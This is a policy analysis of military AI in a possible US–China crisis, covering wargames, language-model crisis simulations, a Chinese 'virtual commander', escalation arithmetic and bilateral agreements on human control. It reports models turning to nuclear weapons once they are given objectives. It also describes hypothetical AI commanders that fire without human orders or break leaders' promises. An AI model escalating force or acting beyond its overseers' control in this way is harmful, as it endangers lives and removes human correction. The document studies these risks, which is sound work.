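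In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran a different kind of game. AI players wrote their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

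League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell whether the written moves or the missing objectives kept the earlier games calm. They propose testing this with a few hundred runs of a single model. If the missing objectives were the cause, the earlier calm would not be very reassuring, because real commanders always receive objectives. Whoever writes an AI commander's mission would then have much influence over how far it escalates.

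The models' behavior probably also depends on which actions they are offered. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models and human participants a range of mild options in a simulation involving the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the American side could choose steps such as a naval patrol through the strait, exercises with allies, a phone call to Chinese officials or a proposal for a summit. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of their own list of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. Across all the subjects tested, the alternatives they proposed were usually a listed option with conditions attached or a mixture of two, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed lists therefore excluded some answers the models would have given, but rarely any that were entirely different from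 the listed options.

Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts that governments keep private.

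Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but did not test it. Outsiders can't easily test it because companies don't publish their training data. League and Dawson did see a model repeat what was apparently in its training data. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. But in their simulated border dispute, the AI players found peaceful ways out until one of them had to win, which suggests that training text can't be the whole explanation.

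Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between machines reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They call it a category error to treat such games as wargames, which exist to study human judgement. Payne agrees that the models must be compared with known patterns of human reasoning before anyone uses them to study human crises. Neither his games nor the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues included human players. League and Dawson reply that machine decisions deserve study in their own right, because people and AI will increasingly make strategic decisions together. These views can all be right, because the games are poor evidence of what American or Chinese leaders would do but the right kind of evidence for what a language model would do in command.

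### From language models to the Chinese virtual commander

These results can't be used to predict how the Chinese virtual commander would behave, because it makes decisions differently and has a different job. Its designers say it recalls stored cases and has an adjustable character. Its job is to direct a military campaign, while most of the models in these tests acted for national leaders deciding whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

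The program's tendency to escalate would depend largely on the cases in its memory. If most were successful attacks, it would probably attack. Its designers could read those cases and add examples of commanders who held back, which would be harder to do with the billions of words used to train a language model. The program's character setting might also work better than the descriptions of pacifists and sociopaths that made no difference to Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams, because it is built into the program rather than added to a prompt. The designers have published no test of this.

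The effect of objectives is the finding most likely to apply to the virtual commander. A program that picks the first plan that meets a minimum requirement will accept more risk when that requirement is harder to meet, as the AI players did once Red had to settle the dispute on its own terms. A report that the virtual commander had been aggressive or cautious would therefore mean little to readers who didn't know its stored cases, settings and mission.

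The tests are more relevant to Chinese programs that use language models. COA-LLM, the framework for directing a simulated swarm, can run on DeepSeek, which gave the least consistent answers about crises of any model in the benchmark. The connection is still loose, because directing a swarm differs from managing a nuclear crisis, and a PLA laboratory could retrain the model.

The results may matter at least as much for AI that advises commanders as for AI that commands. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues asked their models to recommend an action, which is what a staff does, and American headquarters have already used Claude inside Maven. An officer who asks a model once gets one confident answer and can't tell that another run might have recommended something else. A headquarters could ask the same question several times, with the options in a different order, and treat any disagreement between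 the answers as a reason to rely on other advice.

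## What happens in a crisis when the two sides give AI different roles?

If American headquarters kept AI in a staff role while China put an AI commander over real forces, Americans in a crisis would be dealing with a program on the Chinese side. No public evidence shows that any country has given a program that much authority, so forecasts are based on reasoning, a few wargames and some arithmetic. Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls the debate largely theoretical for this reason.

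A hypothetical incident makes the possible pairings easier to compare. An American reconnaissance drone disappears near Taiwan just after a Chinese warship points its targeting radar at it. The drone may have crashed, or the ship may have shot it down. What happens next depends on how fast each side acts, whether it understands the other's signals, whether anyone can pause to check, and whether the forces will keep their leaders' promises.

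### Two staffs

If both sides use AI only as staff, officers in both headquarters have a list of options within a minute. The Americans could send a second drone, move a destroyer closer or jam the warship's radar. Choosing among the options is still the slowest step because people do it, and a missing drone doesn't require a decision within the hour.

A missile warning leaves less time to respond, and software handles much of the process before a person gets involved. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass from sensors through automated processing and data links to a decision-maker. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an enemy another place to interfere with it.

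Staff software can also propose a step that is more threatening than it looks. In the press article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute imagines the United States trying to hit a Chinese target with a long-range missile carrying a non-nuclear warhead. The launch fails, and an AI system picks a submarine just off the Chinese coast instead. The choice is efficient, but it would leave Chinese leaders seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear. If the system only recommends the submarine, an officer can refuse, but one who checks only whether the submarine can reach the target would have no reason to do so.

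Leaders can pause and make promises most easily in this pairing. Either leader can tell the staff to wait, then telephone the other. If Beijing promises that no warship will approach the search area for six hours, it can pass that promise down to captains who understand it and whom Beijing can punish for breaking it.

The political scientist James Johnson doubts that keeping AI in a staff role makes a crisis safe. He argues that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. That would be true in a headquarters where officers deferred to software, as they might if automation bias were strong, but the argument is less convincing if they use software to find the drone's last position and then debate what to do.

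### A staff against a commander

Now suppose an AI commander directs the Chinese ships. The Americans send a second drone to search for the first. The AI classifies the new drone as a threat and shoots it down within seconds, while American officers are still reading their list of options.

American commanders could make up the lost time by authorising their software to respond without them, or they could attack the Chinese command system before it gives its next order. Either step would make the American side more dangerous, even though its AI had only done staff work when the crisis began.

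Both sides would also find signals harder to read. People in a crisis often signal restraint through small gestures, such as turning a ship away or delaying a statement, and a program will respond to these only if its designers built it to detect them. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. In the Taiwan game that Jaffer and Jones describe, the human team shifted its focus from immediate provocations to strategic concerns as the crisis went on, while GPT-4's priorities stayed much the same.

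American analysts would have the reverse problem. If the program moved a ship because it calculated that the new position was slightly better, they might look for a political message that nobody had sent.

The American president could still order a pause, but a telephone call to Beijing would help only if someone there could stop the program before it acted again. An officer on the loop could do that with a working link to the program, but jamming might cut the link when it was most needed.

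A Chinese leader could make the same six-hour promise, but someone would have to turn it into an instruction to the program. The program might then follow it more reliably than a frightened captain would. US officials, however, could not check whether anyone had entered the instruction, or whether the program's definition of "approach" matched what the leaders meant.

If the program broke the promise by mistake, an apology might not be enough. In Erskine's report, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error. She concludes that states should hesitate to replace people with systems that are no more accurate than the people they replace. No experiment in the report tests her judgement about how leaders would react.

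Threats work differently from promises, because automating a threat may make it more believable. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a scenario that Michael Horowitz imagined in 2019, in which President Kennedy has an automated system during the Cuban Missile Crisis and programs it to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the American blockade. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would give the order might have believed that the machine would fire. Cold War strategists compared such moves to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

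The economist Thomas Schelling, cited in a War on the Rocks article, explained that nuclear-armed states can gain a bargaining advantage by manipulating the risk of war, but that this can also lead them into a war by accident. An AI commander would make some of a state's threats more believable because the state's leaders could claim that they were unable to stop the AI. For the same reason, it would make their reassurances less believable. Such threats also work only if the other side knows about the AI system, and militaries usually keep these systems secret.

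### Two commanders

If both sides had AI commanders, they could exchange fire before anyone had read the first report. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but the loss of a fleet would be permanent.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on how forcefully each program replies, not just on its speed. Suppose each program takes three seconds to answer an attack and uses 20% more force than it received. After ten replies, or half a minute, the attacks are about six times as heavy as the first. If each program instead uses 20% less force, the attacks shrink to about a tenth of the first in the same time. Fast programs could therefore also end a clash quickly.

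One side's restraint may not be enough to stop escalation. If one side's program makes each reply 20% heavier than the attack it answers, and the other side's makes each reply 10% lighter, the attacks are still almost 50% heavier after ten replies, five from each side.

Deeks writes that one error that could lead a state to use force wrongly is an unintended interaction between two AI systems. She proposes that close allies test their systems together, in both adversarial and cooperative roles. The United States could do that with Australia or Britain, but it can't run its software against the PLA's before a war, so each side would have to guess the rules the other's software follows.

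To pause, each government would need a way to stop its own program and confidence that the other would stop too. A promise to pause would depend on the instructions each side gave its program, and neither side could inspect the other's program.

| | Two staffs | Staff against commander | Two commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | People set the pace | The AI side moves first, and the other is tempted to delegate or attack early | The programs set the pace |
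| Signals | People read each other, partly through software | People look for intentions, and the program may miss gestures | Each program notices only what its designers taught it |
| Chance to pause | Either leader can order one | Only the staff-assisted side can rely on it | Both sides need a working stop |
| Promises | Officers carry them out and answer for them | One leader depends on instructions to a program | Both leaders do |

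The United States and China are closest to the first column, and people seem reluctant to move out of it. In late 2025 a journalist played one of the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission in a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The players could switch on an AI hub that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. They were told it had reached 95% accuracy in tests, but every group still required a person to give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. The players were staffers and China specialists in Washington, so the game is weak evidence of how Chinese generals would act.

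In the script, the hub then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing soldiers. A side that gives its AI a staff role may still have to explain a machine's mistake.

### RAND's game in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports the wargame that came closest to testing AI as a staff against AI as a commander. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues set the game in a future where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players on the American and Japanese side mostly left decisions to people and put machines in the field. The Chinese side mostly relied on machines for decisions, while people still crewed many of its ships and submarines.

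According to an account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, the game went as follows:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system. This had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on it.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
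3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths.
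6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took some damage and casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The game stopped there, but the American players said they would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that escalation is far more likely, and a miscalculation has worse consequences, when machines make the decisions and people are in the field than when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the force. An attack on a force made up mostly of machines kills few people, so there is less pressure to retaliate.

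The American and Japanese approach also had a disadvantage, because it let China choose when to escalate while the United States and Japan mostly reacted. A government that drew only this lesson from the game might decide to delegate more to AI.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the role of speed is hard to see in the sequence of moves above. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what it was for, and it would have confused them at any speed. The side that kept people in charge made the first move that killed anyone. The escalation may still have been inadvertent, because China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, while its opponents saw a campaign they had to stop.

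Some of the escalation may therefore have come from the uncrewed targets rather than from AI in command. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a later dissertation published by RAND, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war somewhat more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting and increasing its political benefits, all of which could happen with humans in command.

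Laoshi's unclear role also complicates the comparison. The account describes it as a decision-support system, which would make it AI staff, but also says the AI directed the destroyer. The players seem to have treated the system's advice as an order. If so, the game also shows a risk of using AI as staff.

Because RAND drew its findings from a single game, it could not separate the effects of China's use of AI from those of China's other choices. China also began the crisis and wanted to change the status quo. A Chinese team without AI might have fired the same missiles. To find out, researchers would have to replay the scenario many times with the two sides' AI roles swapped.

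### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a rival nuclear power, Purple. CSIS invented the countries so that opinions about China or the United States would affect the players less.

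The researchers randomly assigned the players to two rooms. Both groups had the same forces, aims and news of the crisis, and differed only in their intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew that Purple's AI was about as capable as Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how good it was or how Purple's leaders used it.

Purple's moves followed a script that took the players steadily up the ladder of escalation:

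- In the first round Purple put pressure on Orange, and each player picked three responses from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, informational, economic and military steps.
- In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, and four Green military advisers died. Players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's command network it should affect, such as its sensors, its communications or its weapons.
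- In the third, Purple struck bases, satellites and early-warning radars across the region and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy in the first round, in which part of the network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure in the first round. CSIS concludes that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that this conflicts with the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

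This conclusion is broader than the test. The researchers varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but not its capability or role. No group faced a Purple that had handed command to a program, and the players who knew about Purple's AI assumed in their discussions that people were still in charge.

Twenty-nine people are also too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. If not knowing about a rival's AI doubled the share of people who would choose a harsh response, from 30% to 60%, an ordinary statistical test with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss the increase more than half the time.

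In the first round, the group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, while the uninformed group chose it only four times. The informed group chose responses in the middle of the six-point scale 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the uninformed group. The uninformed players were apparently testing what Purple could do.

In the third round, the difference was statistically significant. Players who knew about Purple's AI made limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know attacked harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that a strong attack would stop the conflict from growing. CSIS sees this as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state attacks partly to find out what its rival's AI will do.

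In the discussions, players also disagreed about whether to attack an AI-assisted headquarters. Some wanted to disrupt the software that helped Purple's leaders decide, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave the software working from old information and make bad advice worse.

### Why the two games point in different directions

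In RAND's game, the American and Chinese sides responded to each other's moves. In CSIS's game, Purple followed a script and escalated whether the players backed down or attacked. The script allowed a fair comparison between the two rooms, but it ruled out the spiral of action and reaction that RAND was watching for.

The researchers also wanted different things from a game. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to new insights. By that standard, the puzzling one-ship blockade was a success. CSIS complains that most claims about AI and instability come from exercises of this kind, which give people a new perspective but do not test a hypothesis. CSIS's own games tested only a narrow hypothesis.

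Despite their differences, RAND's game and the third CSIS round both suggest that ignorance about a rival's AI is dangerous, whether that AI advises or commands. In RAND's game, the Americans could not work out why China's AI had acted as it did, and the crisis grew. In the CSIS round, players who did not understand Purple's AI struck harder. Neither result can show how much more dangerous an AI commander would be than an AI adviser.

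### When is a warning worth acting on?

A simple calculation shows how an opponent's AI commander could make a first strike more or less likely. The numbers are invented, and the losses could be ships, lives or both.

Suppose a country loses 60 if it strikes first, whatever its rival was planning, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if neither side strikes. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability it assigns to an attack. The country therefore strikes if it puts that probability above 0.6, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 60.

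Satellite images then show the rival's missile launchers leaving their garrisons. Under a human commander, this warning sign appears before 80% of real attacks, but also in 20% of harmless cases, such as exercises. The country had put the chance of an attack at 0.20, so in 100 such crises, 20 would be real attacks and 80 would be harmless. The sign would appear in 16 of the real attacks and 16 of the harmless cases. Half of the signs would therefore be real, so the country raises its estimate to 0.50 and waits.

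An AI commander might move its launchers in ways that people find strange, for instance whenever clouds hide them from satellites. Suppose this makes the sign appear in 40% of harmless cases. It still appears in 16 real attacks, but now also in 32 harmless cases, so only a third of the cases with the sign are real attacks. The country that sees it therefore has less reason to strike than before.

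Its belief before the sign decides the matter:

| Chance of attack before the sign | After the sign, human commander | After the sign, AI commander |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50: wait | 0.33: wait |
| 0.30 | 0.63: strike | 0.46: wait |
| 0.45 | 0.77: strike | 0.62: strike |

A chance of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. With a human commander, the sign is four times as likely before an attack as in a harmless case, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by four. The tipping point is therefore odds of 0.375 to 1 before the sign, a chance of about 0.27, and the chance must exceed that for the sign to raise it above 0.6. With the AI commander, the sign only doubles the odds, so the chance beforehand must exceed about 0.43.

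With these numbers, a country is calmer when its rival uses an erratic machine, because the machine's movements carry less information. But the country may also fear the machine itself. If that fear raises the country's first estimate of the chance of attack from 0.20 to 0.45, the country strikes when the sign appears. If the real chance is still 0.20, two out of three such strikes hit a rival that was not going to attack.

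The net effect therefore depends on whether the noise or the fear is greater, and no experiment has measured either. An AI commander could also be more predictable than a human general. If it sent launchers out of garrison for harmless reasons less often, each departure would be a stronger warning sign.

Having time to check can matter more than either effect. Suppose the country facing a human commander can wait for a second, independent sign that is as reliable as the first. The chance of attack rises from 0.50 to 0.80 if the sign appears and falls back to 0.20 if it doesn't. A country whose opponent might act within seconds can't safely wait to find out.

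The example leaves out the rival's reasoning. In a real crisis, the rival is making the same calculation and might strike only because it expects an attack.

### Rong and Hu on striking first

The Chinese military scholars Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng argued in "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (PLA Daily, 21 January 2025) that AI could give an advantage to the side that strikes first. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, not the software that either military uses now. Both work at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, where Jia's team designed the virtual commander, and Hu is the general who was already exploring AI in wargames by 2019.

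They begin with the hope that such AI would prevent wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start because the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will. If AI made those judgements more accurate, wars should become rarer. Rong and Hu accept that AI could remove many miscalculations but give several reasons why war might still become more likely:

- Some wars do not start from miscalculation.
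- AI is itself unpredictable and hard to understand, so it would create a new "artificial intelligence fog".
- Accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident and ready to take desperate gambles.
- AI would favour the attacker, so the best defence would be to strike first.

The last reason changes the losses in the numerical example. Suppose being struck first by a faster and better-coordinated enemy means a loss of 150 instead of 100. The country now strikes if it puts the chance of attack above 0.4. With the erratic AI commander, it strikes after the warning sign if it already put that chance above 0.25. This is slightly below the 0.27 that applied to the human commander at the old loss, so the attacker's advantage has cancelled out the calming effect of the noise.

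Rong and Hu offer little evidence for their claim that AI will favour the attacker, and AI also helps defenders, for instance by tracking incoming missiles. They present a first strike as a danger and do not recommend that China launch one. They also mention the experiments in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, but urge readers to consider how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AI.

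The PLA Daily essay also describes a dilemma in giving AI authority to fire. AI deters an enemy much less without that authority, but granting it would let a machine that lacks empathy decide whether people live or die, and would leave leaders very little room to manoeuvre. The essay doesn't resolve this. Like other PLA Daily articles, it shows which worries Chinese officers may discuss in public, but it doesn't show how the PLA would act.

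Some Americans have argued along similar lines. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes technologists' hype about military AI. One example it gives is the idea that a rival close to building superintelligent AI could create an opening for a preventive strike to disarm it.

### Could AI make a first strike less likely?

The best argument that AI could calm a crisis is that better information could reduce tension. CSIS points out that warnings about AI and escalation often overlook this. Commanders who can see that the launchers have left for an exercise have less reason to fear them. In the numerical example, software that cut false signs from 20% of harmless cases to 5% would make a real warning more convincing, but it would also prevent most false alarms.

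CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a program that learned from real history should treat war as an unlikely explanation for an unusual military movement. This argument is reasonable for a warning program trained on decades of peacetime data, but it may not hold for an AI commander trained in simulated campaigns, because every simulation is of a war.

Zala suggests in Erskine's report that AI software that detects unusual patterns could also make a state more confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. If that confidence lowered the expected harm of being struck first from 100 to 75, the country in the example would strike only if it put the chance of an attack above 0.8. If the other side had a human commander, the warning sign would raise the country's estimate that high only if it had already thought an attack as likely as not.

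The same kind of software can frighten the other side. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND had warned that AI which analysed intelligence faster could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Even if it only advises, a program that finds a rival's launchers increases the pressure on the rival to strike, while one that helps a country protect its own launchers reduces that pressure.

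Good AI staff could be dangerous for another reason. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the United States might become so much better than China at using AI that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan. China would then be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. This danger would exist even if people on both sides made every decision.

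## Does the difference feed an arms race, and have the two governments agreed any limits?

Acton worries that superior American AI could push China into using nuclear weapons early in a war. In peacetime, a country that expects to fall behind has years in which it can respond by building more missiles, speeding up its headquarters or handing more decisions to software. If its rival then feels less safe and does the same, the two are in a security dilemma.

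### How each country uses the other's AI

American officials mostly cite China as a reason to stay ahead in AI generally, not as a reason to change who commands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In November 2026, President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

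The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 bears more directly on command, because it cites adversaries' progress as one reason fully autonomous systems may become necessary. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

RAND (2026) describes AI as central to the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Chinese military writers follow American systems closely. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that China's missile force watches U.S. Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear missiles and has said it wants AI to improve its decision-making. Other Chinese analysts study how American forces use AI to coordinate conventional units and choose targets.

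No American official is known to have cited the virtual commander to justify a programme, although headlines presented it as proof of a Chinese lead. Jia's team compared their own work with the U.S. Army's virtual staff to show that theirs was new, not to warn of a threat.

Officials who want money for a programme also have a reason to talk up a rival. *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning*, by Hans Kristensen and two analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, describes an older example. It concludes that the United States and China each used the other as an excuse to modernise their nuclear arsenals. If a rival is only an excuse, the programme would go ahead anyway, and reassuring the rival would not stop it.

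### Would each build these tools anyway?

Most of the tools in both countries solve problems within their own militaries, so a security dilemma isn't needed to explain them. If the other country gave up its programme, the United States would probably still want AI staff because its headquarters would still have too much data, and China would still have too few generals to play in its simulations.

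Competition has more effect on how quickly a headquarters acts and how much authority it gives to software. Suppose two headquarters each take ten minutes to approve a strike, and each wants to be two minutes faster than the other. One cuts its time to eight minutes, the other to six, the first to four and the second to two. If a proper check takes five minutes, officers on both sides are now approving orders they don't have time to check, even though neither side set out to build an AI commander.

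The public record contains only hints of an arms race. The American doctrine's remarks on autonomy are about the future, and the PLA Daily has not softened its position on human commanders. The two militaries could still be racing in secret. Each would then have to guess how much the other had delegated to AI, and a cautious planner would tend to assume it was a lot.

### Chinese fears for their nuclear missiles

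The evidence for a security dilemma is stronger in nuclear forces. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published its own journalistic review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military, on AI and nuclear weapons. According to Clubic's French account, *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, the correspondent Chris Buckley read the studies himself and interviewed experts and former American officials. A separate RAND study from March 2026 also covers more than 100 articles, but it draws them from 16 PLA-affiliated journals and examines military AI in general.

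The Chinese researchers worry about their country's second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Clubic gives military stockpiles of about 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A country with a small arsenal can deter an attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one, and China protects many of its missiles by hiding or moving them.

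Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears AI would let the United States strike its weapons as soon as they left hiding or began to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said these risks weigh heavily in Chinese strategic thinking. He worries about AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defences being used together, because the defences could stop the few missiles that survived the strikes.

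If AI makes mobile missile launchers easier to find, a country could respond by building more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100 launchers and an attacker can find and destroy 70% of them, leaving 30. If AI raises that share to 90%, only 10 survive, and the country would need 300 launchers to keep 30. It could also build decoys or hide its launchers better, which might be cheaper.

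### The 90-second scenario

Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences made the most quoted claim in the review, that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The 90-second figure is part of a scenario and was not measured on any American system.

It also doesn't shorten the weapons' flight time. A quicker decision would matter most against a target exposed only briefly. If a launcher crosses open ground for ten minutes, a decision that takes fifteen minutes comes too late to hit it there, but one that takes 90 seconds might be in time if a weapon is close enough to arrive before the launcher reaches cover.

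Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI. He expects AI to shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. American AI would therefore do staff work in the Chinese scenario too, finding launchers and preparing options for a person. China could feel threatened by this even if neither country ever builds an AI commander.

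The review has limits as evidence. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review reports fears and forecasts, includes no official statement from Beijing, and doesn't establish that AI can already find China's hidden or mobile missiles. The accounts also don't give the share of the hundred studies that expressed alarm. Researchers who want funding for China's own programmes have a reason to describe the American threat as large.

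Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that AI will make such a first strike possible. Even advanced systems might fail to find a missile under a bridge or pick out a submarine from the noise of the ocean. The attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets at once with no room for error, while the other country kept improving its defences.

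The arithmetic supports their argument. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Few presidents would accept those odds. But Chinese leaders still have to plan for what they imagine American AI can do, and an attacker that trusted its missile defences wouldn't need to destroy every launcher.

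### How China's response could alarm the United States

China is already making its arsenal larger and harder to destroy. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The Pentagon expects it to have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. Xi began this expansion about ten years ago so that enough weapons would survive a first strike. AI can't have been the original cause, but fear of AI could make him less willing to stop the expansion.

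A change in when China would launch may matter more than the number of warheads. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China still holds to its policy of no first use but is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which means it would launch after its sensors detected incoming missiles but before they landed. It is uncertain how much authority China will delegate and how carefully it will check a warning.

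That makes false alarms more dangerous. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* notes that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, calls for rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert but contains very little about false alarms. But in 2026, Chinese researchers at two military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

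Each step has a defensive purpose. The United States wants to find China's launchers to limit the damage in a war. China puts its missiles on higher alert to avoid losing them. American planners then face a larger force that can launch sooner, which gives them more reason to want AI that finds launchers quickly. The Rocket Force is also studying how AI could help its missiles get through defences, which would weaken the protection the United States relies on. This competition over missiles fits the definition of a security dilemma much better than the development of command software does.

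### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report, the White House added that the two leaders had stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary repeated the position.

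The commitment is narrow. It would rule out a program that could launch a nuclear missile by itself, but not one that warned a president of incoming missiles. The Jamestown Foundation points out that a country can use AI to process early-warning data or choose targets while keeping people involved in the decision. Chinese experts have already identified possible uses of AI in nuclear command and communications. The commitment also doesn't cover conventional forces, so an AI commander could direct a fleet armed only with conventional missiles without breaking it.

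The leaders made a political statement, not a treaty, and set up no way to verify it. No official talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed. The two governments had held their first official AI talks in Switzerland that May. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that they then went more than two years without another round. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the Swiss talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them more as a specialised channel for managing risk.

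Neither country has been eager to accept multilateral rules. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. In the United Nations General Assembly in late 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and China abstained. That resolution concerned weapons, so it would have settled little about AI in headquarters even if both countries had supported it. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Limits are therefore most likely to come from agreements between the two governments.

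### The incident channel of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that he left chip export controls out of the proposal. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced both the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

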